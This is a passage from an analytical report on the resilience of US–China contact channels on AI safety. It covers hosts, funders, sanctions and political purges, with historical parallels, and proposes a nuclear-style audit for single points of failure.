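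Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that counted the 12 Track 2 dialogues, has a similar place on the Chinese side. Its founder, Brian Tse, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, and a staff member, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the 2025 edition of the Safety Report. Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. Concordia also runs a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Each of these activities might continue without Concordia, but all would lose translators and organisers who understand both sides. An audit could easily miss Concordia because it usually appears as a partner rather than the host.

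Government penalties can also make a host hard to work with. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on the Entity List, saying that its work on AI models and chips served defence purposes. American organisations need a licence to send a listed body any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The list does not forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers notes that the boundary is unclear for a subject as technical as AI, and expects a chilling effect. An American university lawyer may find it simpler to advise against a meeting than to work out what the speakers can say.

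The IDAIS signatory lists may show this happening. Someone from BAAI signed each of the first three statements, and three of its leaders signed in Beijing in March 2024. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, had a signatory in Beijing and another in Venice. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 and BAAI two months later. That July, nobody from either organisation signed the Shanghai statement, although the meeting was in China and 15 people from other Chinese institutions signed. This is not proof, because other regular signatories, including Zeng, were missing too.

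BAAI had been a useful meeting place. At its conference in June 2024, about eight months before CnAISDA's launch, Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject of a Chinese safety institute. If Washington treated Tsinghua as it has treated BAAI, it would discourage contact through five of the six channels in the tables. Beijing could do comparable damage by sanctioning Brookings, as it did the Hudson Institute.

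### When a funder leaves

Conveners publish less about their funders than about their participants, but two of the channels share a backer. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two funders for its talks with Tsinghua: the Berggruen Institute, founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. The Berggruen Institute was also the partner and host for IDAIS in Venice, and its president signed the statement. The Institute's magazine, Noema, published *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article on the Venice proposals.

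This overlap is not very dangerous. Brookings has had a second funder, and IDAIS has met twice since Venice with other hosts. The Safe AI Forum says it takes no money from AI companies, so a fall in those companies' share prices or a dispute over their influence shouldn't threaten it directly.

Published grants for AI safety research show a larger shared funder, Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. It gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to start Russell's research centre at Berkeley and $2.4 million in 2017 to Bengio's institute in Montreal. It has also supported FAR.AI, whose chief executive signed all four IDAIS statements up to 2025, and the Center for AI Safety, whose director signed in Shanghai. These grants paid for research, not for meetings with Chinese scientists, and Russell and Bengio could find other money. But junior researchers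 and small institutes depend more heavily on this foundation, and a change in its priorities could leave several dialogues with fewer Western participants over a year or two.

AI dialogues have not yet lost a major funder. Nuclear dialogues have, and their experience gives some idea of what happens.

From 2004 the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, ran a Track 1.5 dialogue between the United States and China on nuclear weapons, and a US Defense Department agency paid for it. American officials became frustrated that Beijing would not move the subject into official talks, and some thought the unofficial talks gave it an excuse not to. The Trump administration ended the funding in 2019, and the dialogue did not meet again until March 2024, in Shanghai. During the gap, satellite photographs showed that China was building hundreds of new missile silos, a development the two sides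 might have wanted to discuss.

The loss of money can't explain the whole five years, because China's border was closed for almost three of them. But no other funder replaced the grant in 2019. Private foundations may have hesitated to pay for something the American government had just decided against. The dialogue had also depended on officials being willing to come, and they learned from the cut how their superiors felt.

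In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would end its nuclear programme, after outside evaluators doubted that the programme would reach its main goal. MacArthur was the largest private funder of work on nuclear risk and, by common estimates, supplied between a third and a half of all foundation money in the field. It gave grantees about two years' warning and a last round of grants. The grantees included research institutes and meeting organisers that met Russian and Chinese experts, and many of them then applied to the same few remaining foundations.

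It is hard to point to a US–China dialogue that ended only because a funder left. The notice period helped, and the Carnegie Corporation and some newer donors kept funding the field. The damage was gradual, as institutes left posts unfilled and younger specialists looked for other careers. Unlike the shared cause in the beta-factor model, a funder's exit may weaken all the channels slowly, so that each later closes for what looks like a separate reason.

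The 2025 cuts came with almost no warning. They hit the US Institute of Peace and the Wilson Center, both created by Congress. The Institute of Peace worked on conflicts abroad and had brought American and Chinese experts together on nuclear stability. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, housed the Kissinger Institute on China and the United States. President Trump signed an order on 19 February to shrink the Institute of Peace to the minimum the law required, and a similar order covering the Wilson Center on 14 March. The administration took over the Institute of Peace's headquarters in March and dismissed most of its staff. A judge ruled the takeover unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended her ruling in June. In early April the Wilson Center's president resigned and most of its employees went on leave. The Center also had private donors, but they could not keep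 it working after the government sent its staff home.

Neither order had anything to do with China. These programmes lost their support because of an unrelated dispute, just as Beijing suspended the climate talks over Taiwan. The same happened on a smaller scale to cooperation on AI. The United States had promised $11 million to the international network of AI safety institutes, and Singer and colleagues report that $3.8 million of it was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the administration was dismantling.

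The two main unofficial AI channels were unaffected because private institutes paid for or hosted them. IDAIS met in Shanghai in July 2025, and the Brookings talks continued. But having funders outside government would not have helped against MacArthur's decision. The best protection against that would have been a second private funder with different interests.

### Why conveners invite the same people

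A convener who replaced the people who recur in the tables above could easily make the channels worse. They recur largely because officials trust them, and a dialogue without them might survive a rupture but have no messages to pass on.

The members of the Chinese group can reach the leadership. President Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. Xue chaired the advisory body behind China's 2021 ethical norms for AI, which call for AI to remain under human control. Fu spent her career in the foreign ministry. After the IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS says the officials in Beijing responded enthusiastically, though organisers are likely to report a good reception. Good but unknown engineers probably would not have got those appointments.

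Familiarity between the participants matters too. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Hass describes seven years of talks with Tsinghua as "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and others achieving a lot. People who met only once would probably see only the unproductive kind. By February 2024 the two teams had met nine times and compared how their governments define six terms, including "autonomy" and "human-machine interaction". They had also agreed among themselves that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed much the same principle that November. The experts may not have caused that agreement, but their governments could see in advance that it was possible.

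Edelman adds that such talks give governments "total deniability". Officials can disown a stranger's idea just as easily, but they have no reason to take it seriously.

New people add little redundancy until somebody in power listens to them, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a well-connected expert is available in nine years out of ten, and a message she carries then reaches the leadership with probability 0.8. The channel works with probability 0.72. A second channel that uses the same expert adds nothing. If the second channel instead uses a stranger whose messages get through with probability 0.1, the total rises only to 0.73, because he helps only in the one year in ten when she is missing. A substitute with half her access would raise it to 0.76, and one with equal access to 0.80.

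The members of the group are also less likely to lose access at the same time than their shared university suggests, because their access comes from different places. Fu knows the diplomats, Xue advises the State Council, and Yao's standing comes from science. Zeng has worked with the UN and with Beijing's city government. A reshuffle at the foreign ministry might end Fu's influence there without affecting Yao, but an order from the top leadership could still silence all of them.

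The Brookings–Tsinghua talks show that a dialogue can continue after one of its leaders leaves. John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side when the talks began. He resigned from Brookings in June 2022, during a federal investigation into lobbying for Qatar. The investigation later closed without charges. Hass and others, who already knew the Chinese participants, carried on the talks. On the Chinese side, Xiao has taken a larger public role beside Fu, and appeared with Edelman at a UN conference in Geneva in 2026.

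IDAIS has begun to do the same. He Tianxing, an assistant professor at Tsinghua, and Lu Chaochao, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, signed in both Venice and Shanghai. They are much younger than Yao, and they get to know their foreign colleagues better at each meeting. But attending meetings isn't enough to give them his access to the leadership. They might gain some of it if Yao introduced them to the officials he meets while he can still vouch for them.

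## What does a political purge do to foreign contacts?

Unlike Yao, who can still introduce younger colleagues to the officials he knows, Liu Jianchao never got the chance to hand over his contacts. He ran the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party, which handles relations with foreign political parties, and many people expected him to become foreign minister. *China Detains Senior Diplomat Who Aided U.S. Relations* (Wong and Wei, 2025) reported that the authorities took him away for questioning in late July 2025, after he came home from a work trip. Beijing gave no official account of his case for more than a year.

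A purge is a campaign in which leaders remove officials they distrust or accuse of wrongdoing, usually without warning. It can damage foreign contacts in three ways, often one after another.

First, the contact disappears. Unlike an official who leaves normally, a purged official can't introduce his successor or answer questions afterwards. His foreign counterparts may not know for weeks whether he is ill or in prison, or whom to call instead.

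When a purge leads to the arrest of an official who met with foreigners, his colleagues start avoiding foreigners. Investigators ask whom he met and what he told them, and his past meetings become evidence against him. Anyone who attended the same meetings has a reason to decline the next one. Their withdrawal can do more damage than the arrest. In an invented example, if ten officials talk to foreigners, a purge removes one, and each of the other nine then stops with probability 0.7, fewer than three on average are still talking.

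Finally, the new official may not know the foreign contacts, and even once he does, he may lack the authority to tell them anything useful. An official who owes his job to a purge is likely to clear everything he says with his superiors.

### Why private contacts suffer too

A purge of officials can also close unofficial channels, even without an order to close them, because many Track 2 participants are former officials and most Track 2 messages need a serving official to receive them. If that official is in custody, the professor who used to brief him has nobody to brief. The administrators who approve her meetings also become more careful, since they may have to explain an approval later.

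Foreign contact can make an official more likely to be purged. A private conversation with a foreigner is easy to describe as spying, and the charge is hard to refute because the only other witness is the foreigner. An official's rivals can also use the contact against them. But officials who meet foreigners tend to be senior, and purges often target senior people anyway. Showing that contact added to the danger would require comparing these officials with others of the same rank who had met no foreigners.

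### Stalin's diplomats

*The Soviet Diplomatic Corps and Stalin's Purges* (Kocho-Williams, 2008) describes how this happened to the Soviet foreign ministry, then called the People's Commissariat for Foreign Affairs. In 1937 an officer of the NKVD, the secret police, took over its personnel department. Diplomats fell under suspicion largely because they had met foreigners. That was often enough to condemn them, though investigators frequently invented worse crimes. According to *Stalin's Loyal Executioner*, Nikolai Ezhov, who led the NKVD at the height of the terror, had earlier chaired the party's Commission for Foreign Travel.

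Kocho-Williams, drawing on earlier historians, reports that at least 34 per cent of the commissariat's officials lost their jobs. Of the roughly 100 people in responsible posts, 62 per cent fell victim to the purge and only 16 per cent kept their positions. About half of the ambassadors in Europe survived.

These figures don't show that diplomats were in more danger than other senior communists. Nikita Khrushchev said in 1956 that the NKVD had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidates of the Central Committee chosen in 1934, or 70 per cent. Most of them had nothing to do with foreign affairs. The accusations and the change in policy are better evidence. In February 1938 the leadership decided that ambassadors in most of Europe and Asia should spend six weeks of every six months in Moscow. It also closed consulates and tried to keep foreign diplomats away from ordinary Soviet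 citizens.

Soviet diplomats who kept their posts talked less to foreigners. In June 1937 American diplomats complained that their Soviet counterparts had become impossible to talk to because they were afraid of making a mistake. Foreigners also stopped trusting Soviet diplomats to report conversations accurately to Moscow. Alexandra Kollontai, the Soviet envoy in Stockholm, survived the purge, but her appointment book for 1938 was half the size of those for the previous four years. She found it awkward to meet other diplomats while her government was shooting its own officials.

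Replacements came slowly. On 3 January 1939 Maksim Litvinov, the foreign commissar, wrote to Stalin that nine ambassadorships were vacant, including Washington, Tokyo and Warsaw. Some had been vacant for more than a year. He listed another 107 vacancies lower down, from counsellors to attachés. He had candidates for some of these jobs, but the NKVD would not clear enough of them to work abroad.

Stalin dismissed Litvinov that May. His successor, Vyacheslav Molotov, replaced all but two of the department heads and more than 90 per cent of the junior officials, according to American diplomats. Most of the newcomers had never dealt with foreigners. Kocho-Williams thinks Stalin wanted this, since inexperienced diplomats could not run a policy of their own. Foreign leaders later preferred to deal with Stalin directly, which made contact depend on him alone.

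Yet within four months of becoming foreign minister, Molotov had signed a pact with Nazi Germany. He had little experience of foreigners, but everyone knew he spoke for Stalin, and for making the pact that authority mattered more than old friendships. The pact also needed patient preliminary work, and Georgii Astakhov, the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Berlin, did much of it. The NKVD arrested him in 1940 and he died in a labour camp.

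### Scientists with friends abroad

Soviet scientists learned to avoid foreigners even before the worst of the terror. In July 1936 *Pravda* attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for publishing his best work abroad. Luzin kept his freedom, but Soviet mathematicians largely stopped sending papers to foreign journals.

Others were arrested or shot. Lev Shubnikov, who had spent four years at Leiden in the Netherlands, ran a low-temperature laboratory at a physics institute in Kharkov that also employed foreigners. The NKVD shot him in November 1937. It also arrested two of his colleagues, the Austrian Alexander Weissberg and the German Fritz Houtermans, and handed both to Nazi Germany in 1940. The NKVD also shot the geneticists Isaak Agol and Solomon Levit, who had worked in Texas with the American Hermann Muller.

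Moscow was due to host the International Congress of Genetics in 1937, but the Soviet authorities called it off, and it met in Edinburgh in August 1939 instead. The organisers had chosen a Soviet scientist, Nikolai Vavilov, as president, but neither he nor any of the dozens of Soviet geneticists on the programme came. Foreign contact was only part of the reason. Genetics itself was under political attack at home, so Soviet geneticists might have had trouble attending even if they had never been abroad before.

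After 13 years at Cambridge, Pyotr Kapitsa had more foreign friends than almost any other Soviet physicist, yet he was never arrested. When the NKVD arrested the physicist Lev Landau in 1938, Kapitsa wrote to the leadership and got him released a year later. Stalin's government wanted Kapitsa's research, which probably protected him better than caution would have.

### China calls its ambassadors home

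Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, removed more diplomats but killed far fewer of them. By TIME's count, Beijing recalled all but one of its 42 ambassadors, and by about May 1970 it had replaced only 21. The South China Morning Post counts 41 missions and reports that only the envoy in Cairo remained by spring 1967. *How Chairman Mao once turned China's diplomats into sacrificial lambs* (Erling, 2021) reports that a third of all diplomatic staff had to return and face criticism after Mao read a letter from Austrian Marxists about his envoys' comfortable lives.

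The United States and China had no diplomatic relations at the time, but since 1958 their ambassadors to Poland had met in Warsaw. They met three times in 1966 and twice in 1967. In January 1968 China sent its chargé d'affaires, the embassy's acting head, because it no longer had an ambassador there. The next meeting took place two years later.

The recall was one of several causes of the gap. The Vietnam War had already made the talks unproductive, and China cancelled a meeting planned for February 1969 after one of its diplomats defected in the Netherlands. The recall alone probably would not have ended the talks, because a chargé could read out a government statement as well as an ambassador.

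But the diplomats who remained were afraid of Americans. In December 1969 Walter Stoessel, the US ambassador, had instructions to propose new talks, and he approached the Chinese at a Yugoslav fashion show in Warsaw. They hurried out of the building. Stoessel ran after them and gave the message to their interpreter. Beijing approved, and formal talks resumed within seven weeks. Fear had kept these men from speaking to an American at a party, but it disappeared as an obstacle once their leaders wanted the meeting. (By then the two governments were also trying other routes.)

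Huang Hua, the ambassador who had stayed in Cairo, became valuable when China reopened. TIME's *The World* attributes his survival to Beijing's confidence in his loyalty and skill. In 1971 he became China's representative at the United Nations.

### The removals since 2023

China has removed several senior officials who dealt with foreigners in the past few years. Four of them held quite different contacts.

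| Official | Foreign contacts | What lapsed | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin Gang, foreign minister, removed July 2023 | Former ambassador in Washington; met US Secretary of State Antony Blinken in June 2023 | Visits to Beijing by the EU's foreign policy chief and Britain's foreign secretary | Wang Yi received the British visitor in August and the European one in October, and visited Washington that month |
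| Li Shangfu, defence minister, removed October 2023 | Russia and other partners; almost none with Washington | A meeting with Vietnam's defence leaders | Dong Jun took over in December and spoke to the US defence secretary in April 2024 |
| Liu Jianchao, head of the International Department, missing from July 2025 | Foreign parties; American officials, business groups and think tanks | At least one meeting with an American business leader | Liu Haixing took over in September 2025; how far he revived the American contacts is unclear |
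| Zhang Youxia, senior general, under investigation from January 2026 | Russian officials; US national security adviser Jake Sullivan in August 2024 | No particular meeting known | Unclear |

Contacts recovered fastest after Qin's fall, probably because Wang had done the same job for almost ten years and foreign ministers already knew him. But Beijing can't rely on Wang indefinitely. Cunningham (2025) points out in *China's Foreign Affairs Apparatus Grapples with Succession Challenges* that he was already past the customary retirement age and has no obvious replacement.

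Li's removal may even have made contact easier. Beijing had given the American sanctions on him as a reason for refusing meetings, and his successor, Dong, was not under sanctions. But the military talks had started to recover after the Woodside summit in November 2023, before Dong took office, so the change of minister probably mattered less than the presidents' decision to resume them.

Liu Jianchao's case shows more clearly how one person can connect official and unofficial channels. On a trip to the United States in January 2024, he met Blinken and spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a private institute in New York. He had dozens of other contacts through his department. A week before he vanished, he called on Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Visit by Minister of the International Department of the Communist Party*, 2025). Trivium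 China reported that by 11 August he had missed three events he would normally have attended, including a meeting with the president of the US-China Business Council (*Frontrunner for foreign minister reportedly detained by authorities*, 2025).

Cunningham notes that the authorities also briefly detained one of Liu's deputies for questioning, and a deputy would have been the obvious person to call in Liu's place. A list of names would have shown two contacts at the department, but a single investigation reached both.

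Liu Haixing arrived about two months later. He had spent much of his career in European affairs, according to Newsday, and had never been an ambassador or a vice foreign minister. Cunningham reports that Xi is widely believed to trust him. If so, foreigners may find him more useful than his experience suggests, as they did with Molotov.

China did not officially confirm what had happened to Liu Jianchao until October 2026, 15 months after his last publicly reported appearance as minister on 30 July 2025. Caixin's *62岁中联部原部长刘建超被开除党籍* (2026) (roughly, "Former International Department head Liu Jianchao, 62, expelled from the party") reports that a Central Committee meeting had confirmed his expulsion for serious violations of discipline and law.

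General Zhang was the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations into him and Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of the commission's Joint Staff Department, according to *China Monitor #3*, a bulletin from the CECC, a US congressional commission. Liu had arguably been the more practical contact. His December 2023 video call with General Charles Q. Brown, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reopened contact at that level after the long silence described earlier.

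Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) accuses the two men of forming cliques, disloyalty to the party and taking enormous bribes. The notice doesn't mention foreign contact. Beijing has never explained Qin's fall. It expelled Li for corruption. Cunningham considers misconduct and political manoeuvring as explanations for Liu Jianchao's removal, but says the cause remains opaque. No public evidence shows that any of these officials fell because he had met foreigners.

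Their colleagues might still draw that conclusion, especially where the leadership gives no reason. It is hard to tell how many have become more cautious, since officials who avoid foreigners don't announce it. Contact continued at least at the top, despite the purge of the military's leaders. The expulsion notice appeared on 21 September 2026, days before Xi went to Washington, and the two governments held their AI dialogue that same week, with a vice-premier talking to the US Treasury.

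### Empty desks in Washington

President Trump had already dismissed General Brown in February 2025, eleven months before China announced the investigation of Liu Zhenli, so neither of the men who reopened the line is now available to use it. Sullivan had left office a month before Brown, so any personal tie between Sullivan and Zhang had lost its official use a year before Zhang fell.

The Americans who knew the AI issues also left. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department had led the US delegation to the Geneva talks on AI in May 2024. Chhabra left the White House when the administration changed in January 2025, as political appointees normally do.

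Other departures went well beyond a normal change of government. In May 2025 the White House sharply cut the National Security Council's staff. In July the State Department dismissed more than 1,300 people, most of them on one day, and in December the administration recalled nearly 30 career ambassadors. The recall resembles China's in 1967, but it left many more embassies with their ambassadors, and Trump's own appointee held the post in Beijing.

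These losses have some of the same practical effects. A Chinese diplomat may find that the American he used to call has gone and that nobody has read the old notes. There is some fear too. In April 2025 Trump dismissed several National Security Council staff after an activist, Laura Loomer, questioned their loyalty. Contact with foreigners was not the publicly stated charge, but an official who saw the dismissals might be less willing to try out an unpopular idea on a Chinese counterpart.

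American and Chinese purges are much less alike in what happens to people afterwards. A dismissed American official can usually take her knowledge to a think tank, join a Track 2 dialogue and tell a reporter about it, as Sarah Beran did, and her successor can call her. A Chinese colleague of Liu Jianchao's would be unwise to contact him and may not know where he is. American dismissals can therefore strengthen unofficial channels while weakening official ones, though former officials may have little influence with the administration that replaced them.

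A newcomer with authority can make up for some of the losses in Washington too. Bessent did not have a long career in diplomacy, but he has the president's confidence and meets He Lifeng regularly in the trade talks. The AI dialogue began in September without most of the people who had handled its predecessor. The dialogue would be in more trouble if Bessent left and nobody else had both his access to the president and his working relationship with He.

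### Has a purge reached the AI dialogues?

As far as is publicly known, no purge has removed a participant in the AI dialogues described here. Lianhe Zaobao's *刘建超、钟绍军等33人被开除党籍 李云泽被撤销党内职务* (roughly, "Liu Jianchao, Zhong Shaojun and 31 others expelled from the party; Li Yunze loses his party posts") lists the 34 names from the October 2026 meeting, and none of the scientists and former officials who recur in the dialogues is among them. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng were still taking part in international discussions of AI in April 2026.

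However, the purges have reached a ministry that oversees some of the research groups in CnAISDA. The 34 include Jin Zhuanglong, a former minister of industry and information technology, who lost his party post at the ministry in February 2025, the month CnAISDA appeared in Paris. The launch still went ahead, and nothing public connects the two events.

Chinese authorities have also removed people who would know a lot about military AI. Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026) reports that two successive heads of the armed forces' science and technology commission lost their places in China's top academies without an announcement. One of them, Zhao Xiaozhe, is among the 34. Earlier that year, the engineering academy dropped Wu Manqing, a specialist in cyber and information technology, according to Caixin's *Three Top Defense Scientists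 Removed From China’s Elite Engineering Academy* (2026). Neither Zhao nor Wu is known to have attended an AI dialogue. But a future dialogue on military AI would need people with their knowledge, and their former colleagues may be reluctant to volunteer.

A different vice minister of science now represents China at government AI summits. Wu Zhaohui led the Chinese delegation to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Chen Jiachang led the delegation to the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, according to I-AIIG (2026), Tsinghua's institute for AI governance. Ordinary rotation would explain the change, and there is no public report that Wu is in trouble.

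The removal of a dialogue participant could still go unnoticed for some time. Liu Jianchao had a full public diary, so outsiders noticed his absence within two weeks. If a professor who sees her foreign colleagues twice a year stopped answering email in March, they might not start to worry until the autumn workshop.

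## How can AI contact channels be audited for a single point of failure?

The organiser of that autumn workshop would do better to work out in the spring which other channels depend on the missing professor. An audit does this for a whole set of channels, in eight steps:

1. List the channels and the purpose each one serves.
2. For each channel, ask who permits it, who attends, how they meet, who pays, who hosts, and who carries the message to decision-makers.
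3. Put the answers in a table, with a row for each channel and a column for each question.
4. For each purpose, find the minimal cut sets, starting with single losses.
5. Replay past shocks and see which channels would have stopped.
6. Rank the weaknesses by how likely they are and how long repairs would take.
7. Test the channels with unannounced calls and substitute participants.
8. Repeat the audit after each political change.

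The second step takes the most work, and some of the answers may take months to get. Once the table is full, finding the cut sets takes an afternoon.

### What the method takes from nuclear safety

Three of the ideas come from NUREG/CR-5485, a guide to common-cause failure that Ali Mosleh and two colleagues wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1998. A root cause is the reason a component fails. A coupling factor is whatever lets the same cause reach several components, such as a shared design or maintenance crew. A defence is anything that blocks the cause or the coupling.

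Suppose a technician puts the wrong oil in two backup pumps. The wrong oil is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that one person serviced both pumps. Having a different technician service each pump would be a defence, because one mistake would be less likely to disable both, though it wouldn't prevent mistakes.

In August 2022 the root cause was Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the coupling factor was that one leadership had authority over all eight activities. The officials who ran those activities could do nothing about the visit, so any defence would have had to address the coupling. The six questions in step 2 are an attempt to list the coupling factors for diplomacy.

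Other parts of the nuclear method need changing. Plant analysts start by grouping components that are similar, usually in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, according to the NRC. But channels that fail together may look nothing alike, as the eight activities of August 2022 showed, so an auditor groups channels by what they depend on.

Many nuclear models also treat the components in a group as identical. That is reasonable for four pumps from one factory, but a travel ban might end one dialogue and barely affect another, so each channel needs its own row. With so few ruptures to learn from, an auditor can only rank weaknesses roughly, and also has to ask what someone trying to stop contact would cut, a step the nuclear guide doesn't need.

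The NRC warns that nuclear analysts who are unsure how to draw the groups can overestimate shared failure. Auditors of AI channels can make the same mistake. If they write "Beijing" in every row, they will always find a single point of failure, and may overlook how often a university and a ministry decide differently.

### Eight channels in one table

Public information is enough for a rough audit of eight real channels as they stood in early December 2026.

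Of the eight channels, the two governments designed only the incident channel for urgent warnings. Five can serve technical exchange: the official dialogue, IDAIS, Concordia AI's forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks and a dialogue run by the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, seem to be mainly for explaining intentions and preparing agreements.

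| Channel | Who permits it | Who attends | How they meet | Who pays | Who hosts | Who carries the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official dialogue | Both leaderships | Bessent, He Lifeng; technical staff unknown | In person | Both governments | The trade consultations | Bessent, He |
| Incident channel | Both leaderships | Unknown | Unknown | Both governments | Unknown | Unknown |
| IDAIS | Beijing, through employers | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio, Russell | In person | Unknown | Safe AI Forum and changing partners | Yao and others in Beijing; Washington unknown |
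| Brookings–Tsinghua | Beijing, through employers | Fu, Xiao, Hass, Edelman | In person; online if necessary | Berggruen Institute, Minderoo Foundation | Brookings, Tsinghua | Fu in Beijing; former officials in Washington |
| National Committee dialogue | Beijing, through employers | Mostly unknown | Unknown | Unknown | National Committee; Chinese partner unknown | Beran in Washington; Beijing unknown |
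| Shanghai forum | Chinese ministries | Changes each year | In Shanghai | Unknown | Concordia AI | Unknown |
| Safety Report | Beijing, through employers | Bengio, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng | Mostly in writing | British government | A British secretariat | Zeng in Beijing; Washington unknown |
| UN panel | Beijing, through employers | Bengio, Maria Ressa, Song Haitao, Wang Jian | In person and online | The UN | The UN | Its reports go to all member states |

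"Beijing, through employers" means the Chinese participants usually need approval from employers who answer to the party. Washington appears in that column only for the official channels, because no American office has to approve the others.

Some of these answers come from recent accounts. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, list five Chinese ministries and commissions and the Shanghai government as organisers of the Shanghai conference. They also report that Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Ressa, a Filipino journalist, and that the panel has a three-year remit. Bengio therefore leads both channels that produce written reports, which the earlier count of names did not show.

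*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks since October 2019. The table lists the funders Brookings has named for those talks. Brookings also takes unrestricted donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to Tanner and colleagues. Those donations aren't earmarked for the talks, but a Chinese official who wanted a reason to distrust the talks could point to them.

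Fifteen of the 48 answers are wholly or partly unknown, and nine of those are in the rows for the incident channel and the National Committee. An auditor can run the table twice for each gap, once assuming that the missing answer is something another channel already depends on and once assuming that it isn't. The gap matters only if a weakness appears in one run but not the other, in which case the auditor can look for the missing answer next.

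### What would end urgent warning?

With only one channel for urgent warnings, everything that channel needs is a single point of failure. It seems fair, though, to count one makeshift substitute: Bessent could telephone He Lifeng, whom he knows from the trade talks. Even then, any one of these losses could end urgent warning:

- Beijing's willingness to send and receive messages
- Washington's willingness to do the same
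- the working relationship between the US Treasury and He's office, if the same two offices run the incident channel.

The most important unknown here is whether the Treasury runs the line. That is a reasonable guess, because Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed it. If another department runs it, a collapse of the trade talks would stop the telephone call but might leave the line working.

A warning also has to reach somebody who can judge it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, in which the people who can evaluate advanced models are not the people with authority. Most of the US government's testing expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI does not control the release of models, and in April 2026 the White House forced out its new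 head after four days.

China's foreign ministry has a similar problem. According to Asia Society, it relies heavily on outside experts, including Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua. If the ministry received an American alert, somebody might well call Tsinghua to ask what it meant. Some official contact may therefore depend on the same university as the unofficial dialogues, and checking lists of delegates would not reveal this.

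The lack of a definition of "incident" could also cause delays. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. An officer who isn't sure whether an event counts will probably ask a superior before sending anything.

### What would end technical exchange?

The five channels for technical exchange are much harder to stop. The table shows which of these channels each loss would stop under the current arrangement.

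| What is lost | Channels it would stop | Channels left, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's approval for its experts to take part | All | 0 |
| An open Chinese border | IDAIS, Shanghai forum | 3 |
| The trade truce | Official dialogue | 4 |
| British government support | Safety Report | 4 |
| The UN panel's mandate | UN panel | 4 |
| The Safe AI Forum | IDAIS | 4 |
| Concordia AI | Shanghai forum | 4 |
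| Tsinghua's participation | None, though IDAIS would lose two founders | 5 |
| Bengio | None, though two would lose a chairman | 5 |

Beijing's approval is the only single point of failure. Without it, the Safety Report could still come out and the UN panel could still publish, but neither would connect Chinese experts with anyone.

The next smallest cut set has four members: a closed border, the end of the truce, the end of British support and the end of the UN panel's mandate. If each had an independent one in ten chance of happening in a given year (an invented figure), all four would happen in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If Beijing's approval were equally likely to disappear, its loss would account for nearly all the risk.

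Washington has no equivalent decision available, since American professors would still be free to write for a report produced in Britain.

The answer depends on what counts as technical exchange. If it means comparing unpublished test results, which is probably what safety researchers would find most useful, only the official dialogue, IDAIS and the Shanghai forum remain, because the Safety Report and the UN panel mostly review published evidence. Beijing's approval is still the only single point of failure, but two failures are now enough to end the exchange if one is the loss of the trade truce. The other could be a closed border. It could also be China's rules on technology transfer, which might stop engineers from sharing results at IDAIS or in Shanghai, although officials could presumably authorise an exception for their own dialogue.

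That makes the official dialogue much more important for unpublished results, but it isn't clear that the right people attend. Asia Society says that any serious effort to engage China on advanced models will need CAISI, and that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

### Changing one dependency

Suppose the two governments gave the AI incident channel to offices that have nothing to do with trade. A State Department centre that exchanges notifications with other governments day and night could run the American end, and a similar desk in the Chinese foreign ministry could run the other. The American centre goes back to a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose work Washington and Moscow extended to cyber incidents in 2013, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence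 Around AI and Stability* (2026).

In a repeat audit, the Treasury's relationship with He is no longer a single point of failure, because two channels would have to fail to end urgent warning. If the trade talks collapsed, Bessent might lose his telephone call, but the two desks could still exchange alerts.

Adding lines won't remove the dependence on each leadership's willingness to answer. In September the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A better military line would help if the civilian desks failed, but the same leadership would decide whether to answer both, and Beijing has refused calls on military lines before.

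Switching from telephone calls to written alerts might help more. A call between ministers can't happen until both agree to talk, but a written alert needs only a duty officer with standing orders to accept it and pass it on. Beijing could still choose not to reply, but it would have the warning.

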